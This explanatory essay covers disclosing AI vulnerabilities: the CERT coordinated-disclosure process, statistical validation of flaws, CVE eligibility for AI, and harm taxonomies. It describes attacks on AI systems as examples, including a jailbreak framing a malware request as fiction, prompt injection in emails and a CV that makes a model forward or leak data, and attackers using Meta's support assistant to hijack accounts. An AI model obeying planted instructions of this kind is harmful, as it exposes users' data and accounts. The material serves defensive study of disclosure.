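# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems and identifying who is at risk

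## What AI vulnerabilities are and how disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a weakness in a computer system, usually first the organisation that can fix it and later the public. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has passed reports of software weaknesses between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them. Researchers and companies are now adapting the practice to AI systems, whose faults range from chatbots that give away other people's accounts to face-analysis services that misjudge one group more often than another. Much of this adaptation is difficult because software disclosure assumes an attacker, a defect in the code and a vendor who can ship a correction, and an AI system can do harm when any of these is missing.

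### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy may be explicit, like a developer's published rules of use, or implicit, like the expectation that a service reads all faces equally well. This definition comes from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a common reporting form for AI and treats "flaw" as the broadest term. The wording is close to the definition of a vulnerability in the CERT Coordination Center's software security handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, but that definition covers only security policies. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, instead measures a flaw against the model's stated intent and scope.

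For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, reproduces a record of a researcher who ran photographs of professional basketball players through two emotion-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Without any attack, both services read more negative emotion in black players than in white ones. Face++ scored black players as angrier even after the researcher allowed for how much each player was smiling.

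A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In April 2026, hackers discovered one in the AI support assistant that Meta had put on Facebook and Instagram to help with account recovery. The assistant would link an existing Instagram account to a new email address if they asked in plain text.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, with or without an attacker. A driver-assistance system that might fail to stop for people standing in the road is a hazard from the day of its release. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, loss or a policy violation. The cases collected by Allmendinger and colleagues include a crash in which a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot drove into five police officers.

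People in the field don't use these terms consistently. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them by profession. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability". But their reporting form also asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. That seems a better way to separate the two, because a published report can help an attacker but doesn't make a sensor more likely to fail. The meaning of "incident" also varies. The CERT Coordination Center counts an attempted violation of a security policy as an incident, so a failed break-in is an incident in computer security but usually not in an AI incident database.

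Jailbreaks are a common attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user wants output that the model's safeguards should block, and writes input that gets the model to produce it. For instance, the user might present a request for malware as a scene from a novel.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, an email containing such text might cause an assistant asked only to summarise someone's inbox to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

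### Coordinated disclosure in software

Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed or stated time. The first edition of the CERT guide (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to two questions that everyone who learns of the weakness keeps asking: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? The process ends when they have nothing left to do and no one else to tell.

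Written versions of the process go back at least to 2002, when Christey and Wysopal proposed one. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council followed with a framework in 2004, and international standards now cover disclosure (ISO/IEC 29147) and vendors' internal handling of reports (ISO/IEC 30111). Christey and Wysopal called their version "responsible" disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center prefers "coordinated" because vendors and finders disagree about what is responsible. Vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders object to slow patching on the same grounds.

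The people involved have fairly fixed roles. A finder discovers the weakness and usually reports it too. The vendor made or maintains the product. Deployers run it, and have to install any repair. A coordinator, such as CERT itself, steps in when the finder cannot reach the vendor, when the two disagree about whether the problem is real, or when several vendors may have it. One organisation can hold more than one role: a cloud company is often vendor and deployer at once. When things go well, the sequence runs like this:

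1. The finder documents the weakness and reports it to the vendor or a coordinator.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, commonly within 24 to 48 hours, and validates it, which mostly means reproducing the problem.
3. The vendor ranks the problem against its other work, isolates the cause, looks for other routes by which an attacker could reach the same code, and builds and tests a repair. The finder may test it as well.
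4. Vendor and finder agree on a date and show each other drafts of what they will publish.
5. On that date the vendor releases the repair, and both publish an advisory that explains the problem and how to obtain the fix.
6. Deployers install the repair.

Householder and colleagues give 45 to 90 days as the normal range between reporting a vulnerability and publishing it, and they advise both parties to treat this as a starting point for negotiation. They also warn that the rest of the process is futile if nobody deploys the fix.

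Three shared reference systems help people keep track of vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a unique number for a publicly known vulnerability, so that people can tell they are discussing the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

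A finder does not have to coordinate disclosure. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, often with working attack code, and may give the vendor no warning. Supporters argue that customers can then take their own precautions and press the vendor for a fix, and that other researchers can check the claim. Full disclosure keeps the public informed, but it also gives attackers the same information before any fix exists.

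Keeping a vulnerability secret protects a vendor's trade secrets and spares it bad press, and some finders choose secrecy in the hope that no attacker will discover the weakness. Householder and colleagues note that data on how such cases turn out are hard to find, since the cases are hidden by definition. Secrecy can also fail because someone else may find the same weakness. For example, more than one party independently found Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in widely used encryption software, and it ended up with two CVE identifiers. A vendor can also take a middle course and tell only its own customers. That can work for a specialised product with few customers, but hardly at all for software that anyone can download.

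Coordinated disclosure protects the people who depend on a product between the discovery of a vulnerability and its repair. Meanwhile, the finder has to trust the vendor, and the public remains unaware of a danger that a few people already know about. Waiting is reasonable as long as the vendor is really working on a repair and attackers have not already found the vulnerability. If either condition fails, the case for waiting weakens quickly.

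### Where AI strains the process

Security specialists saw early that machine learning would fit this scheme badly. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, proposed extending software disclosure policies to attacks such as evasion (altering an input so that a model misreads it), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and model copying. Slides from the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) raised the question of what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. The infrastructure has been slow to adapt. The CERT Coordination Center's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes the main vulnerability databases as heavily biased towards traditional computing. Longpre and colleagues, who propose a remedy and so may have reason to stress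 the problem, say AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

The first difficulty is validating the report. A software bug generally appears whenever the right conditions hold, so a vendor can reproduce it by repeating the finder's steps. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, an analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing and closing the case. The analyst would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Bias also has to be shown statistically, because one misread photograph proves nothing. The finding about the basketball players, for example, exists only as a difference between averages. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), an earlier version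 of the paper by Cattell and colleagues, lists the need to meet thresholds of statistical validity among the differences between AI issues and software ones.

Repairing an AI model is harder still. A software vendor can isolate the faulty code and change it, but the inner workings of a trained model are often opaque even to its developers, as the CERT Coordination Center points out, and the flaw may have no specific location. Some weaknesses affect every model trained by a particular method. The centre's advisory VU#425163, for example, concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. All such classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to force a wrong answer. A coordinator has no obvious party to notify about this weakness. The inventors of gradient descent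 do not run the affected products and could not repair them by publishing another paper. The developers who have used the method are too numerous to list, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a given product contains such a model.

The vendor of an AI system tends to make a flaw rarer or less damaging through further training, filters on inputs or outputs, or fewer permissions for the model. Householder and colleagues regard such mitigation as a stopgap until a real fix is available. For an AI system, there may never be such a fix, in which case the agreed publication date cannot be timed to a patch. The CERT Coordination Center acknowledges that in conversations with AI developers it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. When other software cannot be fixed, users can be advised to switch to something else, but this advice has been contentious even when switching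 was easy. In 2004 the centre caused a controversy by suggesting that users of the most popular browser switch to another one. A company that has built its product around an outside supplier's model cannot switch so quickly.

Flaws in hosted models are harder to recheck than flaws in ordinary software. A report about one version of a program stays checkable for as long as somebody keeps a copy, but a hosted model runs on the provider's machines. The provider can change the model, its filters or its standing instructions without telling the public or, as Allmendinger and colleagues observe, the companies that deploy it. A finder who cannot reproduce a flaw a week later doesn't know whether the provider fixed it, changed something unrelated or changed nothing, with the flaw just not appearing on that attempt. The model's name is also not enough to identify what was tested. Developers told Longpre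 and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude, for instance, spans several families, versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To act on a report, the developers need to know the version, how the user reached the model and where the user was. Most of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

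Central control also has an advantage, because the provider can fix a hosted system for most of its customers at once. Householder and colleagues warn that deployers will not bother to install a fix if nobody tells them what it is for, but with a hosted model there may be nothing to install. Silent repair still leaves rival developers whose models share the weakness uninformed, along with the people the flaw has already hurt. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a similar gap in how AI flaws are reported. Reports often go to a single vendor, and the person who sends one is not checking whether other vendors have the same structural weakness, so that job falls to a coordinator.

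The deepest mismatch is that much AI harm involves no attacker. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and used language models to sort them by type of risk, with human checks on samples. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43%. The share with no hostile party must be somewhat lower than the remaining 57%, because that figure includes attacks on AI systems themselves. The databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover, but the number of incidents with no hostile party is still large. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%.

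The argument for temporarily keeping a vulnerability secret depends on there being adversaries who could exploit it. The CERT Coordination Center describes coordinated disclosure as a way to reduce adversaries' advantage while a vulnerability is being repaired. If a system misjudges black faces or gives dangerous advice to people in distress, keeping the flaw secret for 90 days doesn't hinder an attacker, and it deprives the people at risk of a warning they could have used. The developer may still deserve a short period to check the finding, but that is a much weaker reason for the finder to wait than keeping the information from criminals.

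### Who can repair a flaw and who bears the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish between AI actors and AI subjects. An AI actor is an organisation that provides or uses an AI system. An AI subject is a person, group, organisation or other entity that the system affects, whether or not they use it.

The attacks on Meta's support assistant show that AI actors and AI subjects can be entirely different parties. The attackers used the assistant to reset passwords and bypass identity checks. They took over the accounts of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, as well as the old Obama White House account. They defaced some accounts with pro-Iranian messages and offered others for sale. Meta was the AI actor, as both provider and deployer, and only Meta could change the assistant's permissions. The AI subjects were the account holders,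 many of whom may never have used the assistant themselves, since the attackers reset the passwords through it.

When software has a flaw, people at risk can often still protect themselves by installing a patch. The owners of these accounts had no patch to install, and an owner who did not know how the attackers got in could not have reported the flaw either. The CERT Coordination Center's list of those with a stake in a vulnerability includes finders, vendors, coordinators, deployers, and the consumers who buy and use the product. Instagram's account holders barely fit the last category, and the Turkish newspapers and the basketball players do not fit any category on the list.

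## Deciding whether a finding is a flaw worth reporting

Someone who sees an AI system misbehave first has to work out whether they have found a flaw or an ordinary mistake. AI systems make mistakes all the time, and a developer who received a report about every one of them could do little with the pile. Five questions, taken in this order, sort most findings:

1. Which policy or stated purpose does the behaviour violate?
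2. Does the behaviour recur?
3. Does it take an attacker to bring it about?
4. Has it already harmed someone?
5. Could anyone act on a report?

A finding that violates no policy, or that nobody could do anything about, does not need a report. The answers about recurrence, attackers and harm mostly affect how much evidence the finder needs and how quickly the recipient should respond.

### What the system is supposed to do

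Cattell and colleagues base their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, on a system's stated purpose. They would extend the model card, in which a developer describes what a model is for and where it falls short, to cover the whole system around the model. Under "intent", the developer would give a mission statement and precise measures of performance. For example, the maker of an image generator might promise pictures free of demographic bias, and the maker of a malware detector might promise false alarms on no more than one in a thousand harmless files. Under "scope", the developer would list the known problems it cannot or will not fix within the next year. A company could state that its language model has no protection against prompt injection.

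A flaw is then unexpected behaviour that contradicts the card, so the same output can be a flaw in one product and not in another. For example, if a developer records that its language model can produce hate speech, hate speech from the model alone is not a flaw. But if the developer adds a filter and claims that the combined system blocks hate speech, a finder who gets hate speech out of that system has a valid report.

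Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to separate flaws from mistakes. Users expect a spam filter to let some junk through. A report of one missed email gives the vendor, at most, another training example, and even thousands of missed emails may not prompt a software change. But if a finder discovers an easy method for getting messages past the filter, the vendor has a real problem, because adding a few examples at the next scheduled retraining may not fix it. Not every case is this clear. Some failures are unacceptable to a developer even once, and others become visible only across billions of data points.

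To report a flaw under this scheme, the finder submits inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. A single example is enough to open a case. The vendor checks that the examples support the description, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It may reject the report if it fails either test, or if the examples are incomplete or unrepresentative.

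The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. Appeals matter most when only the vendor can check the claim, because the panel can examine confidential data that the vendor would never show the finder. If the data do not refute the finding, the panel recognises the flaw and the vendor has to start repairing it. The panel also has to settle cases where the card is too strict or contradicts itself. For example, a hiring model might miss a promised demographic split by a small margin that the industry considers normal, or a moderation system might be unable to treat two political groups alike because one breaks the system's other rules far more often. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and vendors to resolve most reports without the panel, as they do with software.

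Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, an automated system keeps the examples and reruns them at intervals. The vendor can add them to its own tests, and everyone involved can see whether the flaw returns in a later version of the model.

The developer writes the model card and can choose to include very little. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for Mistral's base model as too sparse for their process, and they accept that many flaws can't be reported when a model is released for others to build on. This discourages disclosure, because finders can hold a developer to any exact error rates it publishes, but a developer that promises nothing can reject almost every report as out of scope.

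Their remedy is a "common use" clause. When a use of a general-purpose model passes some threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments, the developer has to add it to the card, and finders can then report flaws in it. A chatbot company could not exclude medical questions forever if a large share of its customers asked them. If a report concerns a use the card does not cover, the panel decides whether the use is common, assesses the harm and consults the vendor. It can then recommend accepting the report, revising the card, or telling the public about a problem that is still formally out of scope.

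The clause only partly closes the gap. Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold blank, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own models. With a hosted model, the company also holds the usage figures. Cattell and colleagues suggest that an independent body could eventually keep a shared list of common uses, which would take this decision away from the companies. Even then, the panel considers harm only after finding that a use is common, so it could still exclude a rare use with grave consequences.

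Cattell and colleagues planned to try the scheme at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention in 2024. Participants would write statistically valid reports, vendors would respond to them, and independent experts would settle disputes. The organisers intended to hand out detailed model cards, so the exercise could test how people handle reports but not what a company does when it can write a model card with little detail.

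A finder does not have to accept a narrow scope as final. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, to include violations of implicit policies. It is best to quote the developer's own promise if there is one. Otherwise, the finder can name the expectation that the system violated and explain why its users reasonably hold it.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a finder sends the same prompt to a model 20 times and gets a harmful answer 10 times. The observed rate is 50%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. Here, the interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%.

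One common method, the Wilson interval, works from the observed rate p, the number of attempts n, and z = 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It gives these results:

| Harmful answers | Attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | 20 | 1% to 24% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
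| 200 | 400 | 45% to 55% |

The number of attempts needed depends on the claim. Ten harmful answers in 20 attempts are ample proof that the prompt works and that the first success was not a fluke, but they are too few to establish that it works half the time. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points takes around 400 attempts. As the first row shows, 20 harmless answers in a row do not establish that a model lacks the flaw.

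Claims about bias need more data because they compare two rates. A face-analysis service might misread 10 of 20 photographs of one group and 5 of 20 of another. The first rate is double the second, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the service treated both groups alike (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). With 80 photographs per group and the same two rates, the chance falls to about one in 500.

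These figures mean little unless the finder reports every attempt. Ten harmful answers in 200 attempts is a rate of 5%, even if the report shows only those ten. The finder should also explain how they chose the inputs, because twenty runs of one prompt show how that prompt performs on that version of the model but little about other wordings.

Cattell and colleagues worry about abuse by both parties. A finder with an agenda can select examples that make a sound system look biased. A vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming that its system is performing within normal limits, when nobody outside the company can check. An honest finder can counter suspicions of selective reporting with a complete log of attempts, but outsiders can expose a false dismissal only if they have access to the vendor's data.

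Weak reports have become a serious burden for the people who receive them. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which runs the CVE numbering system, held an online forum about the bugs that AI tools now find in ordinary software. Participants said their workload had risen sharply and that the reports included duplicates, false positives and invented findings. Speakers asked for short submissions with just enough detail to reproduce the problem, plus a working demonstration, tests and, where possible, a proposed repair. A finder who reports an AI flaw can rarely offer a repair, so the demonstration and the log matter more.

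### Attackers, harm and the power to act

A jailbreak that rarely works can still be a serious vulnerability, because an attacker can usually try again and needs it to work only once. When there is no attacker, the danger depends on how often the failure comes up in normal use. A failure rate of one in 100,000 is negligible for a tool with a few hundred users, but a service that answers a hundred million questions a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

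The same technique can be a serious vulnerability in one product and nearly harmless in another. Prompt injection may not matter much in a chatbot that can only talk, but Cattell and colleagues point out that it matters a great deal once the system can reach someone's email or calendar. The finder should therefore test both whether the model follows the injected instructions and what an attacker could gain from the product.

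If someone has already been harmed, the finding is an incident, and the finder doesn't need to show that the behaviour is common enough to matter. The attack on Meta's support assistant mattered whatever its success rate, because strangers had taken over people's accounts. The finder still has to show that the AI system contributed to the harm, which can be difficult when people made decisions along the way. A lack of known victims is much weaker evidence that a finding doesn't matter. The people affected may not know that an AI system was involved, and a hazard is worth reporting because there is still time to prevent the harm.

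The last question is whether anyone, not only the developer, could act on the report. Cattell and colleagues describe a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased but that is later found to be biased against a group the auditor did not examine. The vendor can try to correct the model, and the auditor can examine more groups next time. Meanwhile, the model's users and members of the affected group can change how much they rely on it. A report can therefore be worth making even if the developer does not know how to fix the flaw.

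A finder who shows again that image classifiers in general are vulnerable to adversarial examples gives nobody a reason to do anything new. Showing that a particular security camera is vulnerable to them, however, could lead its owner to post a guard.

### Whether AI flaws should get CVE identifiers

A finder may also want a CVE identifier for a security flaw, because much security work depends on these identifiers. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries that have one, so when government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean having a CVE identifier. Commercial scanning tools tend to identify a product's version and look up the CVE identifiers for that version.

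In 2020 Jonathan Spring and three colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute worked through what would happen if machine-learning flaws received these numbers. They began with flaws in algorithms and took as their test case VU#425163, the CERT Coordination Center's advisory on classifiers trained by gradient descent. They compared it with the CVE rules of the time:

- An issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. This was no help, because nobody owns gradient descent. By contrast, the old cryptographic algorithm MD5, which does have a CVE number, has a standards body responsible for it.
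- An issue should count if it violates the product's security policy. Spring and colleagues argued that an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses might serve as such a policy. An attacker violates it by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare.
- An issue may count if it has a negative impact. Some systems trained by gradient descent would be harmless to attack, but surely not all of them.

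Read literally, the rules called for giving the flaw a single number that would cover every affected product, because there was no known way to train a model securely by gradient descent. Several of the centre's analysts still thought it belonged in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. They pointed out that the flaw had no owner and that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every numbered vulnerability promptly, and the only remedy here was to put layers of other defences around the model. Spring and colleagues did not settle the question.

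They then considered giving the number to a trained model instead. Their example was a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known person detectors. A trained model is a specific file with a version, and one of the two detectors had been available for download since 2016. The advice could also be more specific. A building's operator could impose a dress code, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed shirt.

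The drawback of assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models was that every released model would carry unresolved ones, because as far as anyone knew, an attacker who understood a model's defences could defeat any model. Researchers might stop sharing their models to avoid the stigma. The volume looked manageable, since Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred new numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019.

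Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisations that assign numbers must not decide a case solely on the type of technology, and the rules now list AI as an example. These organisations should reject anything without a security impact, which excludes most bias. They should also reject ways of evading detection, unless the product's maker explicitly claims that it detects a specific pattern and it fails to do so. This would normally exclude a trick for getting past a spam filter and, arguably, a jailbreak that gets past a content filter. As with model cards, a company can therefore reduce what counts as a flaw by claiming less about its product. The program has since updated the rules, so anyone applying for a number should check the wording of the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*.

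More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In December 2024 a member of the CVE Program's board urged it to define limits for AI because outside organisations might otherwise do so first (CVE Program, 2024). The following month the program noted that a survey of its AI working group about which cases deserved a CVE number had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and other problems, and its members told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

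The numbers assigned so far fit that view. One went to a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the flaw. The case is close to an ordinary software vulnerability because it has an identifiable product, a list of affected versions, stolen data, and customers who had to install an update.

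Flaws in hosted models are much less likely to qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and generally does not assign numbers to problems on its own servers. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 1.6% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems depend on. About 670 entries, or 0.5% of all entries, involved attacks on AI itself. These figures are estimates because the classification was automatic.

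There is a dispute over whether AI vulnerabilities need their own category. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that they do not fit the existing one. Security databases are built on the assumption that a patch or a change of settings will resolve a problem, whereas attacks such as poisoning and evasion exploit the way a model processes information. Cattell and colleagues go further and propose a separate register, Common Flaws and Exposures, which would also accept bias and other failures that involve no attacker.

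NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* presents the opposing case. It would require two questions to be answered before a model gets a CVE number: has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and is the problem specific enough to this model that a number would help users fix it? The paper answers no in almost every case, because any model can be attacked if people can query it without restriction. It compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through a badly written website. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. The paper's one likely exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, since the corrupted file is a distinct object that people can track.

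NVIDIA's argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, because users would learn as much from a single CWE entry as from a thousand separate CVE numbers. The comparison with databases is less convincing. A web developer can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping user input apart from commands, but the builder of an AI application has no equally dependable way to keep a model from following planted text. Models also differ in their weaknesses. If one version leaks its training data far more readily than another, the companies using it could switch, but they would need a way to learn which version to avoid. The CVE Program (2025) has considered adding AI tags to ordinary CVE records as a compromise.

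Tags would make AI vulnerabilities easier to find, but they would not extend the CVE system to new kinds of flaw. An emotion-recognition service that rates black faces as angrier exposes no data and gives no attacker access, so it would not qualify for a CVE number however many people it affected. A separate register is needed much more for flaws like this one than for security vulnerabilities, many of which the CVE system can already handle.

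## Classifying the harm a flaw can cause

Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applicants and write them feedback. A researcher finds two flaws. Hidden text in a CV makes the model put other applicants' salary and health details into the feedback, and the model ranks women below men with the same qualifications. The researcher has tried the leak only on test files, and nobody else seems to have found it. But the company has been rejecting applicants based on the rankings for six months.

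A complete classification records four facts about each flaw:

| | The leak | The ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The model obeys text planted in a CV and can read other applicants' files | The model scores equal qualifications differently by sex |
| Kind of harm | Loss of privacy | Discrimination and lost jobs |
| Who suffers | Applicants whose files the model can read | Women who apply |
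| Has it happened? | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes, for six months |

Engineers need to know that the model obeys planted text before they can repair the leak, while applicants mainly need to know whose details the model could reveal. The company owes people a remedy if the harm has already happened, but otherwise only has to prevent it.

One label cannot cover all four facts, because they vary independently. The same weakness in a shopping assistant might expose credit card numbers, and an unprotected database could expose the applicants' health details with no AI involved. Even the kind of harm is a poor guide to who suffers it. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded the two separately. In their data, 169 incidents involved disinformation or surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or concentration of power. Only 37% of these incidents affected society as a whole, although they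 sound like harms to society.

### The main schemes

The broadest scheme comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, wanted to reduce the confusion that arises when people use one word for different risks. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents, then revised an existing taxonomy until it fitted what they had collected. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

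| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
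| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting |

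A companion taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for developers and auditors. The earlier frameworks covered only eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so a company that relied on just one would probably overlook many risks.

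The MIT domains mix harms, such as discrimination, with failures, such as security vulnerabilities, and misuse, such as fraud. People can commit fraud with a system that is working perfectly. Slattery and colleagues ease the problem of mixed categories by allowing a risk to fall into several domains.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) taxonomy, which deliberately leaves out causes. It draws on more than 1,500 entries in the public repository of the same name and is meant for journalists, campaigners and the general public. It has nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.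 These contain 69 specific harms, such as identity theft and loss of livelihood, and coders can assign as many as apply to an incident. They mark a harm as "actual" if public sources state that it occurred, and as "potential" if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a framework for first deciding whether an event counts as AI harm at all. The framework requires an AI system, an entity that suffers or could suffer harm, and a direct link between the two. The link exists if the harm would not have occurred had the AI been absent or behaved differently. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, it was not AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the train's brakes after a maintenance check. A 2018 collision in Arizona,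 in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, does count because the car's model had struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

The CSET framework also separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. Actual harm is an "event", and harm that could reasonably happen is an "issue". For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, that is a near miss, which is a type of issue. Running the light at an empty junction is also an issue, because the same failure could hurt someone later.

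Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, focus on how technology and social inequality combine to hurt people. They observe that lists of system failures help people examine a technology but often don't help them anticipate whom it will hurt. From 172 articles and frameworks, they derived five types of harm:

- **Representational harm** reinforces unjust beliefs about a group. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" might return mostly pictures of Black women.
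- **Allocative harm** deprives people of opportunities or money, such as jobs and housing.
- **Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- **Interpersonal harm** includes harassment, invasion of privacy, damage to health and loss of control over one's life.
- **Societal harm** affects knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, needed definitions that countries with different laws could share. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

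- (a) injury or damage to health, including mental health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. A serious incident involves a death or comparably grave harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

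None of these schemes describes a technical failure precisely enough for an engineer to repair it. MIT's security subdomain, for instance, covers AI systems, the tools used to build them and the hardware they run on. The finder therefore also needs to describe the failure and add a CWE entry if a suitable one exists.

### Two flaws under three schemes

The MIT, AIAAIC and CSET schemes classify the recruitment model's flaws quite differently. The table uses the version of the CSET scheme that Hoffmann and Frase adapted for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harmful AI behaviour.

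| Scheme | The leak | The ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | Loss of privacy; security vulnerability | Unfair discrimination |
| AIAAIC | Privacy loss (potential) | Discrimination and opportunity loss (both actual) |
| CSET, adapted version | No category of its own; possibly a violation of rights | Differential treatment; financial loss |

The MIT labels classify the leak as both a threat to privacy and the result of a security weakness. But they do not distinguish the leak, which is still hypothetical, from the work women have already lost. The companion taxonomy does not make this distinction either, because its timing category separates risks that arise before deployment from those that arise after it.

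The AIAAIC labels show this difference but omit the planted text. A break-in at the company's database would get the same privacy label, though it would need an entirely different fix. The test for "actual" harm also depends on public sources. A confidential report may have no such sources, so a company using the taxonomy internally would need its own standard of proof.

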